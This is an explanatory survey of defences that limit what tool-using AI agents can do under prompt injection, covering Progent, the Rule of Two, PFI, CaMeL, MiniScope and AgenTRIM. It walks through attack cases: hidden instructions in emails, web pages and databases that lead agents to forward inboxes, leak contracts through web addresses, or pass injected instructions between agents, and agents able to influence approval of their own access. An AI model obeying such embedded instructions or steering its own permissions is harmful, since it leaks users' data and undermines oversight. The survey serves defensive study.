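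However, a language model writes the policy. It writes the first version from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read any outside material. After each tool call, this model decides whether the policy might need to change. It does so without seeing the call's result, which might contain an attacker's text. If it decides a change may be necessary, it then reads the result and proposes a new policy.

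Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The instructions are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of those recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox.

| Step | What the agent tries to do | Policy in force | Outcome |
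|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the to-do email | P₁ allows only a search for that sender and subject | Progent allows it |
| 2 | Look up the user's Slack name | P₂ adds reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack, after approval | Progent allows it, and the agent learns that the name is "alice" |
| 3 | Read the 20 most recent emails | P₃ allows Slack messages only to "alice" | Progent allows it, and the agent reads the attacker's instruction |
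| 4 | Email the inbox to the attacker | P₄ is the same as P₃ | Progent refuses, because no rule allows sending email |
| 5 | Post the summary to "alice" on Slack | P₅ is the same as P₄ | Progent allows it, and the agent finishes the task |

The attacker might also fool the language model that writes the policy. After step 3, that model could propose a rule allowing the agent to send email. Progent would classify this change as an expansion and ask for approval. The attack would fail at step 4 if the approver refused, but the inbox could go to the attacker if the approver accepted.

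### How a solver tells narrowing from expansion

Progent has to decide which proposed changes need approval, and it makes this decision by comparing sets of tool calls. Write P(c) for the result of checking the tool call c against policy P. If the policy allows the call, Progent leaves it unchanged, so P(c) = c. If not, Progent replaces the call with the fallback. The set of calls that the policy allows is therefore

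A(P) = {c : P(c) = c}

A new policy P′ is a narrowing if the old policy P already allowed every call that P′ allows, or A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other change is an expansion. A policy that removes nine tools and adds one is still an expansion, because it allows at least one call that the old policy blocked.

These sets are usually far too large to list, since the text of a Slack message alone can take endless forms. Progent instead turns each policy into a logical formula. For a tool t with arguments v, the formula Φ(P, t, v) is true when no "forbid" rule matches the arguments and at least one "allow" rule does. The new policy is a narrowing if, for every tool and every possible set of arguments,

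Φ(P′, t, v) ⇒ Φ(P, t, v)

Progent gives this statement to Z3, a solver that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Z3 looks for a counterexample, which is a call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. It finds none when P₃ replaces P₂, because P₂ allowed Slack messages to anyone and P₃ allows them only to "alice". Progent therefore applies P₃ automatically. If the language model proposes a rule that allows sending email, Z3 finds a counterexample, because the new policy would allow an email to the attacker.

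This leads to the guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Between one approved expansion and the next, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls what the language model proposes. But the solver only compares each policy with the one before, so it can't show that the first policy was suitable. If the language model's first policy lets the agent email anyone, the solver will not reject it.

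The paper lists other limits. Progent can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones. It doesn't protect against misleading text in the agent's answers, and it doesn't yet cover agents that work by clicking on images of a screen. A user who makes an ambiguous request or approves a bad expansion of the agent's permissions can leave it with more than it needs. When developers install Progent as a relay between an existing agent and its tools, it misses any tools built into the agent.

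### What the results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with hidden attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, while Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agent completed about as many of its users' tasks with Progent as without it.

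The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that try to steer a user towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop such attacks. They also always allowed harmless tools that only read information.

In these runs, Progent accepted every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this to represent a careless user, which made it a hard test in that respect. But it also meant the solver's verdict never blocked anything, so the runs did not test the guarantee that expansions need approval. The 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o chose permissions and how well Progent enforced them.

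The paper compares other approval settings on AgentDojo. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When Progent applied updates that narrowed the policy and refused all that expanded it, attacks succeeded slightly less often than when it accepted every update. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. This last result assumes a careful reviewer who would never let an agent send money to just anyone, so it depends on how reliable real reviewers are. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which would keep the number of review requests low.

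Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When the researchers used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attacks succeeded.

Results were similar with other models. Attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% when different language models wrote the policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% when Claude Sonnet 4 ran the agent, and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Progent therefore seems to help even when the model already resists most attacks.

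### Attackers who adapt, and harder tasks

A defence that works well against fixed attacks may do worse once attackers know about it. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their own system, Progent. One added a line telling the policy-writing model to permit whatever the attack needed. Progent again accepted every expansion, yet the attacks succeeded only slightly more often than before.

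Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security tools, repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B both running the agent and writing the policies. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step so that the policy-writing model might allow it. Attack success fell to 2.6%, possibly because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. This is therefore a rather weak test of a determined attacker.

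*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stronger, adaptive attacks, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote hidden instructions, observed which ones succeeded and revised them over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini running the agent, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against no defence and 7.7% against Progent. PIGuard, a program that looks for malicious text, had blocked every fixed attack on the same model but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five of the ten defences in the study had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on this model low, and the adaptive attacks weakened all of them except Progent.

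Vague requests made most agents easier to attack. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material, as in "do all the tasks on my TODO list". They succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for two more precise kinds of request. Progent kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request, but often by allowing only tools that read information, which presumably prevents an agent from completing much of a to-do list.

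*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these permissions can reduce task completion. All 60 of its tasks require an agent to change its plan after it starts, compared with only 6 of the 97 in AgentDojo. The outside material also contains instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 37.80% to 1.69%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.33% to 6.67%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 51.67% to 25.00%.

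Li and colleagues found that Progent's language model did poorly at choosing permissions from a larger set of tools. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until Progent had blocked nearly every useful tool. This makes the 1.69% weaker evidence, because an agent with so few usable tools can't do much for an attacker. Narisetty and colleagues found a smaller drop in completed tasks in their own test. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and the protected runs needed about fifteen times as many calls to the language model per task.

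Choosing the permissions seems to be harder than enforcing them. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes an agent that can generate only the actions a fixed policy allows, and adaptive attacks on it never succeeded. When a language model chose the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios.

Newer models are harder to assess because many have probably been trained on the best-known attacks. The fixed attack in AgentDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would look excellent. Ma and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. They concluded that, across all five main models, fixed attacks often make defences look stronger than they are. Most models in these studies are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, and it is uncertain how well Progent would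 work with the leading ones.

### What a 1% failure rate means over repeated attempts

An attacker can often try many times, for instance by sending a hundred emails to someone whose agent reads them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack on an agent using Progent has a 1% chance of success, the rate measured on AgentDojo, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Against an agent with no defence, where 39.9% of attacks succeeded, two attempts would give about the same chance. On these assumptions, Progent makes an attacker need about fifty times as many attempts, but a persistent attacker can still succeed.

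Real attempts are probably not independent. The 1% is an average over many pairs of tasks and attacks. It could mean that every pair succeeds 1% of the time, or that one pair in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a failed attack would be useless, but an attacker who found a pair that works could exploit it every time.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The success rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent, which would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not the protection that a system like Progent provides.

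Enforcement outside the model could behave differently because some calls stay forbidden however often the attacker tries. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this, using assumptions about how often a model obeys an attacker. Their strictest checking program let through 4% of single attacks. When an adaptive attacker could try up to 25 times, the figure rose to only 8%, compared with the 64% expected if each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success. In the worst case they considered, an attacker who controlled the model completely and tried every available attack achieved something unauthorised in 23% of episodes, but never an action the researchers had rated as severe, such as changing the settings of industrial equipment.

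The best argument for outside enforcement may be that a fixed set of permissions rules out some harmful calls entirely, while a model's resistance to attack changes how often they occur. Progent provides the same kind of limit only when someone refuses bad expansions of its policy. If Progent accepts every expansion, each new attempt is another chance to widen the policy.

### What security guidance asks for in 2026

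*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes least privilege its first principle for agents. It asks developers to check access to tools before each action and to limit the rate of calls so that attempts to gain further privileges become visible. Deployers should keep agents from having excessive access to the computers they run on. An agent that needs more access should obtain explicit authorisation for it rather than inherit it from broad permissions granted at deployment. Progent's approval step for expanding permissions follows the same idea.

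The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities, so its advice is fairly general. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance for organisations is more detailed. It warns against relying on a prompt, or on a belief that the agent will only do certain things, instead of firm limits on access. Each agent should have its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. Its permissions should cover small tasks, such as drafting a support ticket, and separate reading from writing. Deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges should require extra approval.

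Microsoft describes how over-privilege usually develops. A team gives an agent broad read access because this is quick to set up and the task seems harmless. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write access, and nobody reviews the agent's permissions as a whole. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's ordinary permissions minimal and granting further ones temporarily, so that they expire automatically when the work is finished.

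Under the guidance, every connected service should also check the agent's permissions on each call, rather than assume that an earlier program has done so. Logs should record which permission the agent used, on whose behalf it acted and what it changed. Organisations should practise disabling an agent and reversing its actions before they need to. Microsoft also recommends reviewing the combined effect of an agent's permissions.

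## The case that permissions control access but not outcomes

Progent and similar systems block tool calls that an agent's permissions don't allow. Some security researchers think these checks are necessary but not sufficient. A permission determines what an agent can reach, but harm can come from how the agent uses several permissions together, even when a developer has applied least privilege perfectly.

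Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to read a folder of supplier contracts, check the suppliers' websites for new prices and email a summary to a colleague. The agent needs permission to read the folder, fetch web pages and send email to do this task, so least privilege can't remove any of these permissions, and a reviewer would have no reason to refuse them.

One supplier has hidden an instruction on its website for the agent to email competitors' contracts to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it fetches a page, reads some files and sends a message, all of which it has permission to do. The supplier would then have the contracts even though it never had access to the folder.

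Even if the developer allows email only to the colleague, the agent can still send data out by fetching web pages, because a web address can carry data. The hidden instruction could be to open a page on the supplier's site with the competitors' prices added to the end of the address, which the supplier's server would record. Limiting the agent to the suppliers' websites wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker's site is one of them.

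### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data this way from any agent that combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

Willison's advice to people who connect tools to an agent themselves is to avoid the combination entirely. Vendors can fix leaks in their own products, usually by blocking the route the data took, but they can't protect a user who mixes tools from different sources. He also distrusts products advertised as detecting 95% of attacks, because that rate would be unacceptable in web security.

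Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's version because it includes payments and deletions as well as leaks. Meta allows tasks that need all three properties but calls for supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

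The purchasing manager could follow the rule in several ways. The agent could read only price lists from sources the company trusts. It could research prices in one session with no access to the contracts. Or it could browse first, then permanently lose web and email access before opening the folder, and leave the manager to send the summary. In the last case, the hidden instruction would still be in the agent's context, but the agent could not send anything out.

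Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, so an agent that reads only trusted material could still delete the wrong database. It can also fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Why reviewing tools one by one misses this

A developer might review an agent's 20 tools one at a time, but those tools form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 triples (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6). Suppose five of the tools read private data, four others bring in outside text and three others send messages. Then 60 of the triples (5 × 4 × 3) complete the lethal trifecta, and the developer would not find any of them by reviewing each tool separately.

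The Rule of Two makes this manageable. A reviewer can label each tool for the three properties, which takes 60 judgements, and software can then check any set of tools. This works only if the labels are right. For example, a tool that fetches web pages must be labelled for external communication as well as untrustworthy inputs. A single tool can also have all three properties, as Willison found with a GitHub connector.

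The rule also covers only the combination it describes. An agent that can change suppliers' bank details and approve payments might need a second check even if it never reads anything untrusted. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes letting companies forbid such combinations. Each role would have a maximum set of permissions, and a classifier would choose among them for the current task. Noyan has built a dataset of 600 synthetic office tasks for evaluating the scheme, but says this work doesn't yet show how well the scheme performs.

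### Permissions spread over several agents

Developers could give the three permissions to three different agents, so that no single agent has the lethal trifecta. But if the agents pass their results to one another, the system as a whole has it again.

Christophe Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (July 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents run. Least privilege limits what each agent can access directly. Parisel's "least autonomy" also limits what an agent might reach through other agents it can influence.

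The method begins with a map of the organisation's resources, arranged as a tree. The whole company is at the top, followed by divisions, departments and smaller units, with individual resources at the bottom. The distance between actions *a* and *b* on two different resources is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources: 0 for the whole company, 1 for a division, 2 for a department. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering belong to the same division. If F is 1.75, the distance between an action in Finance and an action in Engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The distance between two actions in different divisions is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875.

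The next step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first could strongly influence the second. An arrow requires a point of contact, such as a direct communication channel or a file that the first agent can write and the second can read. It also requires enough distance between what the two agents can do. For a shared file, the method takes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read, and draws the arrow if this distance reaches a threshold, θ, set by the organisation.

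An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No two actions within any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a set budget, τ.
2. The organisation has explicitly approved every arrow.
3. No agents are in a position to collude.

Collusion can be unintentional. It covers cases where an agent can both approve access and influence the agent receiving it, where an agent can influence the approver of its own access, and where linked agents together reach areas the organisation wants to keep separate.

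Parisel applies the method to ten invented agents, with θ at about 0.22 and τ at 0.5. Two agents exceed the budget through their own permissions alone. Two pairs count as colluding, although all four agents are within the budget. In one pair, one agent needs the other's approval to read a restricted resource, but it can write to the evidence queue that the other reads. It could therefore influence the decision about its own access. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would probably not reveal this.

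This illustration doesn't test the method on a real organisation, so it doesn't show how often the method would raise false alarms or miss real dangers. The method treats every direct communication channel as two-way and ignores timing. It also gives reading a file and deleting it a distance of zero, because both actions concern the same resource. A serious leak within one department could also fall below the threshold, because the distance depends mainly on the organisation's structure.

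OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, uses the similar term "least agency" for a different principle: an agent should have no more freedom to act on its own than its task requires. Least privilege determines whether the purchasing agent can send email at all, while least agency concerns whether it can send one without the manager's approval, how long it can work unchecked, and whether the job needs an agent. An ordinary program could collect prices from a few known websites, for example, and a hidden instruction on one of those sites would not affect the program.

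The ICRC has a related concern that nobody may have assessed the joint effect of autonomous weapons that make several strikes or operate in swarms. Suppose several weapons each destroy a military radar, and each strike also damages part of the local electricity supply. A target-type limit would allow every strike, because each radar is a military objective by nature. The civilian harm from each strike might be small, but together the strikes could cut off power to a hospital. The ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and scale address this more directly, because they reduce the number of strikes a commander has to assess together. Engineers can identify some dangerous combinations of tools in advance, such as the lethal trifecta, but the joint effect of strikes depends much more on where and when they happen.

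### Prompt Flow Integrity keeps untrusted text away from the planner

Engineers have responded to these objections by controlling where data may go, as well as which tools an agent may use. Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed eleven real attacks and found that failures to control information flow were more common than failures of least privilege.

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), the system developed by Kim and colleagues, divides an agent in two. A trusted agent plans the work and can use every tool. An untrusted agent reads outside material and has few tools or none. Suppose a user asks for the date and place of an event and wants the answer emailed to someone:

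1. The trusted agent searches the web.
2. PFI stores the results separately and gives the trusted agent only labels for them, such as #DATA0 for a page's address and #DATA1 for its text.
3. The trusted agent asks the untrusted agent to extract the date and place from #DATA1. The untrusted agent reads the page itself, including any hidden instruction.
4. PFI stores the answers and returns two new labels to the trusted agent, so the page's text still hasn't reached it.
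5. The trusted agent writes an email containing the labels. PFI alerts the user, because text from an untrusted source is about to enter an email. If the user approves, PFI replaces the labels with the text and sends the message.

When a task requires an agent to follow outside instructions, such as an installation guide, PFI shows them to the user, who decides whether to trust them. If the user agrees, the trusted agent receives the text itself.

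Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo after modifying some tasks and adding attacks that used false information instead of commands. With GPT-4o and no protection, at least one attack succeeded on 81% of the tasks. With PFI, no attack succeeded. But the researchers counted an attack as failed whenever PFI alerted the user, so this result depends on users refusing the dangerous requests.

PFI also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 81% to 62%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share from 80% to 65%. Across all the models and both task sets, Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent had completed and the protected one had not. About three-quarters of these failures occurred because the model misused the labels or wrote poor requests to the untrusted agent. These models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better.

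Users received an average of 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 if they had to approve every tool call. Someone who gives an agent 20 such tasks a day would still see about 30 alerts, which might lead them to approve requests without much thought. The agent also took 63% longer and cost 88% more to run.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, also separates planning from reading. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after what he considered two and a half years of alarmingly little progress.

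*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a "privileged" language model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program before seeing any outside data. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan requires information from an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools.

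The interpreter attaches tags to every piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the data inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's rules. A simple plan for sending someone a message could run as follows:

| Step in the plan | What the interpreter does | What an attacker could affect |
|---|---|---|
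| Read the messages in a chat channel | Stores the messages and tags their source | The text of a message |
| Find Bob's email address in them | Sends the text to the quarantined model, then stores the address with the inherited tags | The address |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | Checks the tags against the rules before making the call | Who receives the message, unless a rule blocks it |

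An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan but could supply a false address for Bob, and the agent would send the message there. A rule against using recipients from untrusted sources would prevent this, but it would also block the message when the address is genuine. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it.

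CaMeL could protect the purchasing manager's contracts even if the agent kept all three permissions. A tag would mark the contract prices as readable only by company staff, and a rule would block any call that sent them to an outside email or web address. The agent could still use both tools for other data. This addresses the lethal trifecta more directly than removing one of the permissions, if somebody writes the right rules.

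### What CaMeL costs, and what happens when agents work together

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent delegates to four specialist agents. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

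The difficulty arises partly because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. Some restrictions are deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers think the added security is worth the loss of usefulness.

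CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other instructions. In one experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. The coordinator asked one agent to query a database and another to send the summary. CaMeL protected all three agents, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

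The attacker's text didn't change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the attacker's instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model acted on the instruction and added an email to the plan. The applicants' details went to the attacker as well as to Julie.

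Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter stops agents from putting anything derived from a tool's output into the instruction channel. They tested the fix on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. On AssetOpsBench, the separate channels reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

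GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded. They also tested CaMeL without any rules about where data could go, so the results show how well it prevents attackers from adding steps to a plan, but not how well it prevents leaks through steps already there. Stricter rules could stop more leaks but also block more legitimate tasks.

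CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, which makes it hard to enforce requirements about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Refusing forbidden calls can't make the agent do this. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks every path through the plan before any tool runs, and has the model repair a plan that could leave a ticket open. CaMeLoT can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

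### Harms that remain when the data flows correctly

An attacker can still influence choices that the plan leaves open. Suppose the plan says to renew a contract if the supplier's website shows a valid safety certificate, and otherwise to ask the manager. The supplier posts a false certificate, and the agent renews the contract. The supplier has chosen between two steps that were already in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this as a failure of CaMeL's guarantee. Progent can't prevent this kind of attack either.

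Rules about data also depend on someone deciding which sources to trust. In their tests, Kim and colleagues classified all US government and university websites as trusted, along with two news organisations and every email address at the user's company. Trusting these sources reduces the number of alerts, but an attacker who had broken into a colleague's email account could get past PFI.

CaMeL works best with tools that have a clear meaning, such as "send an email to this address". A rule about recipients is much harder to apply to a general-purpose tool such as a command line, which can send data in many ways.

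Finally, an agent can do harm with no attacker involved. The purchasing agent might misread a trusted contract and tell the colleague that it renews automatically, when it expires next week. The agent has permission to read the contract and sends the summary to the right person, but the company could still lose its supplier.

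## Who should decide what an agent may do on each task

Progent, CaMeL and similar systems enforce rules, but someone has to decide what the purchasing manager's agent may do with the supplier contracts. An administrator could set its permissions by role, a language model could write them for each task, or the manager could approve requests one at a time. The company could also rely on the agent to use no more access than it needs.

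### Why fixed permissions fit agents badly

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android app usually does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it, and a reviewer can check that list against the code. An agent has no fixed code to check because it puts together a new series of tool calls for each request, and the request may be vague or change halfway through. This is probably the best argument for judging an agent's actions as they arise.

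New tools also appear quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The study counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent confined to an allowlist written last month can't use any tool created since then.

Suppose a supplier moves its price list from a web page to a spreadsheet. A purchasing agent that may only fetch web pages can't finish the job, even though the manager would have let it open the spreadsheet. If the company lets the agent open any file, a hidden instruction can do much more damage. Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, who developed the Conseca system, argue that rules written in advance will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical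 Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). States that want control over autonomous weapons to fit the context could object to a fixed list of targets on similar grounds.

Refusals can be expensive, as Li and colleagues found when Progent left GPT-4o unable to finish most of its tasks.

Knowing the exact task doesn't always settle which permissions are the least an agent needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, it found more than one minimal set of permissions, each allowing different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. If one set exposes the user's calendar and another exposes their contacts, somebody has to judge which would do less harm. Microsoft's scale of permission levels is too coarse to help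 much, since it gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 functions and one that reaches 355.

Judging actions as they arise also has a drawback, because by the time an agent needs a new permission, it has often read outside material, some of which an attacker may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a developer could clear the agent's context before setting new permissions. That would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

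### An administrator who sets permissions by role

According to Noyan, companies typically configure an agent with a fixed set of credentials for every tool its role might need, and the agent holds all of them on every task. A purchasing agent might therefore be able to make payments when its task is only to compare prices.

This arrangement requires no work from the user and adds almost no delay. The administrator decides before the agent has read anything from outside, and no attacker can persuade an agent to use a credential it doesn't have.

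Administrators seem to grant far more permissions than are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test software), 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, and an account may hold an unused permission for a rare emergency. But agents reach company data through access controls built for people and ordinary programs, so they may well have too many permissions as well.

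In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined connectors, which link assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and identified six real deployments with more permissions than necessary. These cases confirm that the problem exists, but not how common it is or how much harm it causes.

Administrators can improve role limits by testing them on example tasks. Noyan checked the role limits in a company policy against the dataset of 600 synthetic office tasks. At first, 46 tasks conflicted with the limits. After several rounds of revising both the policy and the tasks, only 3 did. A real company can't rewrite its employees' tasks to suit the policy, so it would probably find more conflicts than this.

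Noyan's scheme, in which a classifier narrows these limits for each task, can also run in a mode that records requests that don't fit the task but blocks nothing. That would let a company see how often its rules are wrong before it enforces them.

### A language model that writes permissions for each task

A language model can tailor permissions to a task that no administrator foresaw. Conseca, MiniScope, AgenTRIM and PAuth all take roughly this approach, but they leave very different decisions to the model.

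Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), uses a language model to write a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context that the developer trusts. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy. When the software refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else or ask the user for confirmation. A wrongful refusal therefore doesn't have to end the task.

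Keeping untrusted text away from the policy generator protects it from hidden instructions, but the generator can still make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* argues that this weakness undermines Conseca's guarantee, because the design assumes that the generator is safe. An attacker who controls the agent through a hidden instruction could also get around a good policy by having the agent predict the rules and then string together actions that each look harmless.

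MiniScope lets the model decide less. The agent's model plans the tool calls, and a solver works out the smallest set of permissions the plan requires. These permissions come from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. Each service groups its functions into bundles called scopes. One scope is broader than another if it allows everything the other does and more.

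Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give an agent more access than it needs. Suppose a task needs two calls. One scope allows the first call and two unrelated functions, and another allows the second call and two different functions. Together they would give the agent six functions. If a third scope allows both calls and two other functions, using it alone would give the agent only four. Such overlaps are common. On Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

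MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. It gives each scope v a variable x(v), which is 1 if the agent needs the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it allows. If W(i) is the set of scopes that would allow call i, the solver has to

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 over the scopes v in W(i), for every call i in the plan

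The condition means that each call needs at least one chosen scope that allows it. Developers can measure permissions differently, for example by counting deleting an email as worse than reading one.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that chose the permissions themselves. They used synthetic requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Commercial models scored 70% to 83% for choosing the optimal permissions, and open models scored 20% to 34%. The solver seems better at choosing permissions once a task is a list of calls, but a model still has to write the list.

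One of the paper's own examples shows a further weakness. A user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent's plan then includes both sending and deleting, so MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to Gmail. If the user refuses, the email is not deleted, but the agent also stops without sending the reply.

MiniScope guarantees that no tool call exceeds what the user has granted, even if an attacker controls the model. It offers no protection within those permissions, so an agent allowed to send messages could still send one to the wrong person.

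Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, describe a system that changes the available tools at every step. Before deployment, AgenTRIM tests each tool and labels it low-risk if it only reads information, or high-risk if it changes something. The agent then proposes its next tool calls, and the available tools depend on what it proposed:

- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, the agent can use any low-risk tool.
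- If all of them are high-risk, it can use only those it proposed.
- If it proposed a mixture, it can use the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A language model also judges every high-risk call. It receives only a short summary of the task so far, based on the user's request, earlier tool calls and their results. In one example, a file contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. The unprotected agent follows it, but AgenTRIM withholds the payment tool.

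On AgentDojo, agents with AgenTRIM suffered fewer successful attacks than agents with the benchmark's four defences, and they completed more tasks than agents with no defence. The summaries seem to help agents keep track of their work, because task completion fell considerably when the researchers removed the summaries. Agents used only about a quarter of the tools that AgenTRIM made available, but the unused tools were all low-risk. The protection is less certain than MiniScope's, however, because the judge is a language model and an attacker's text might influence it through the summary.

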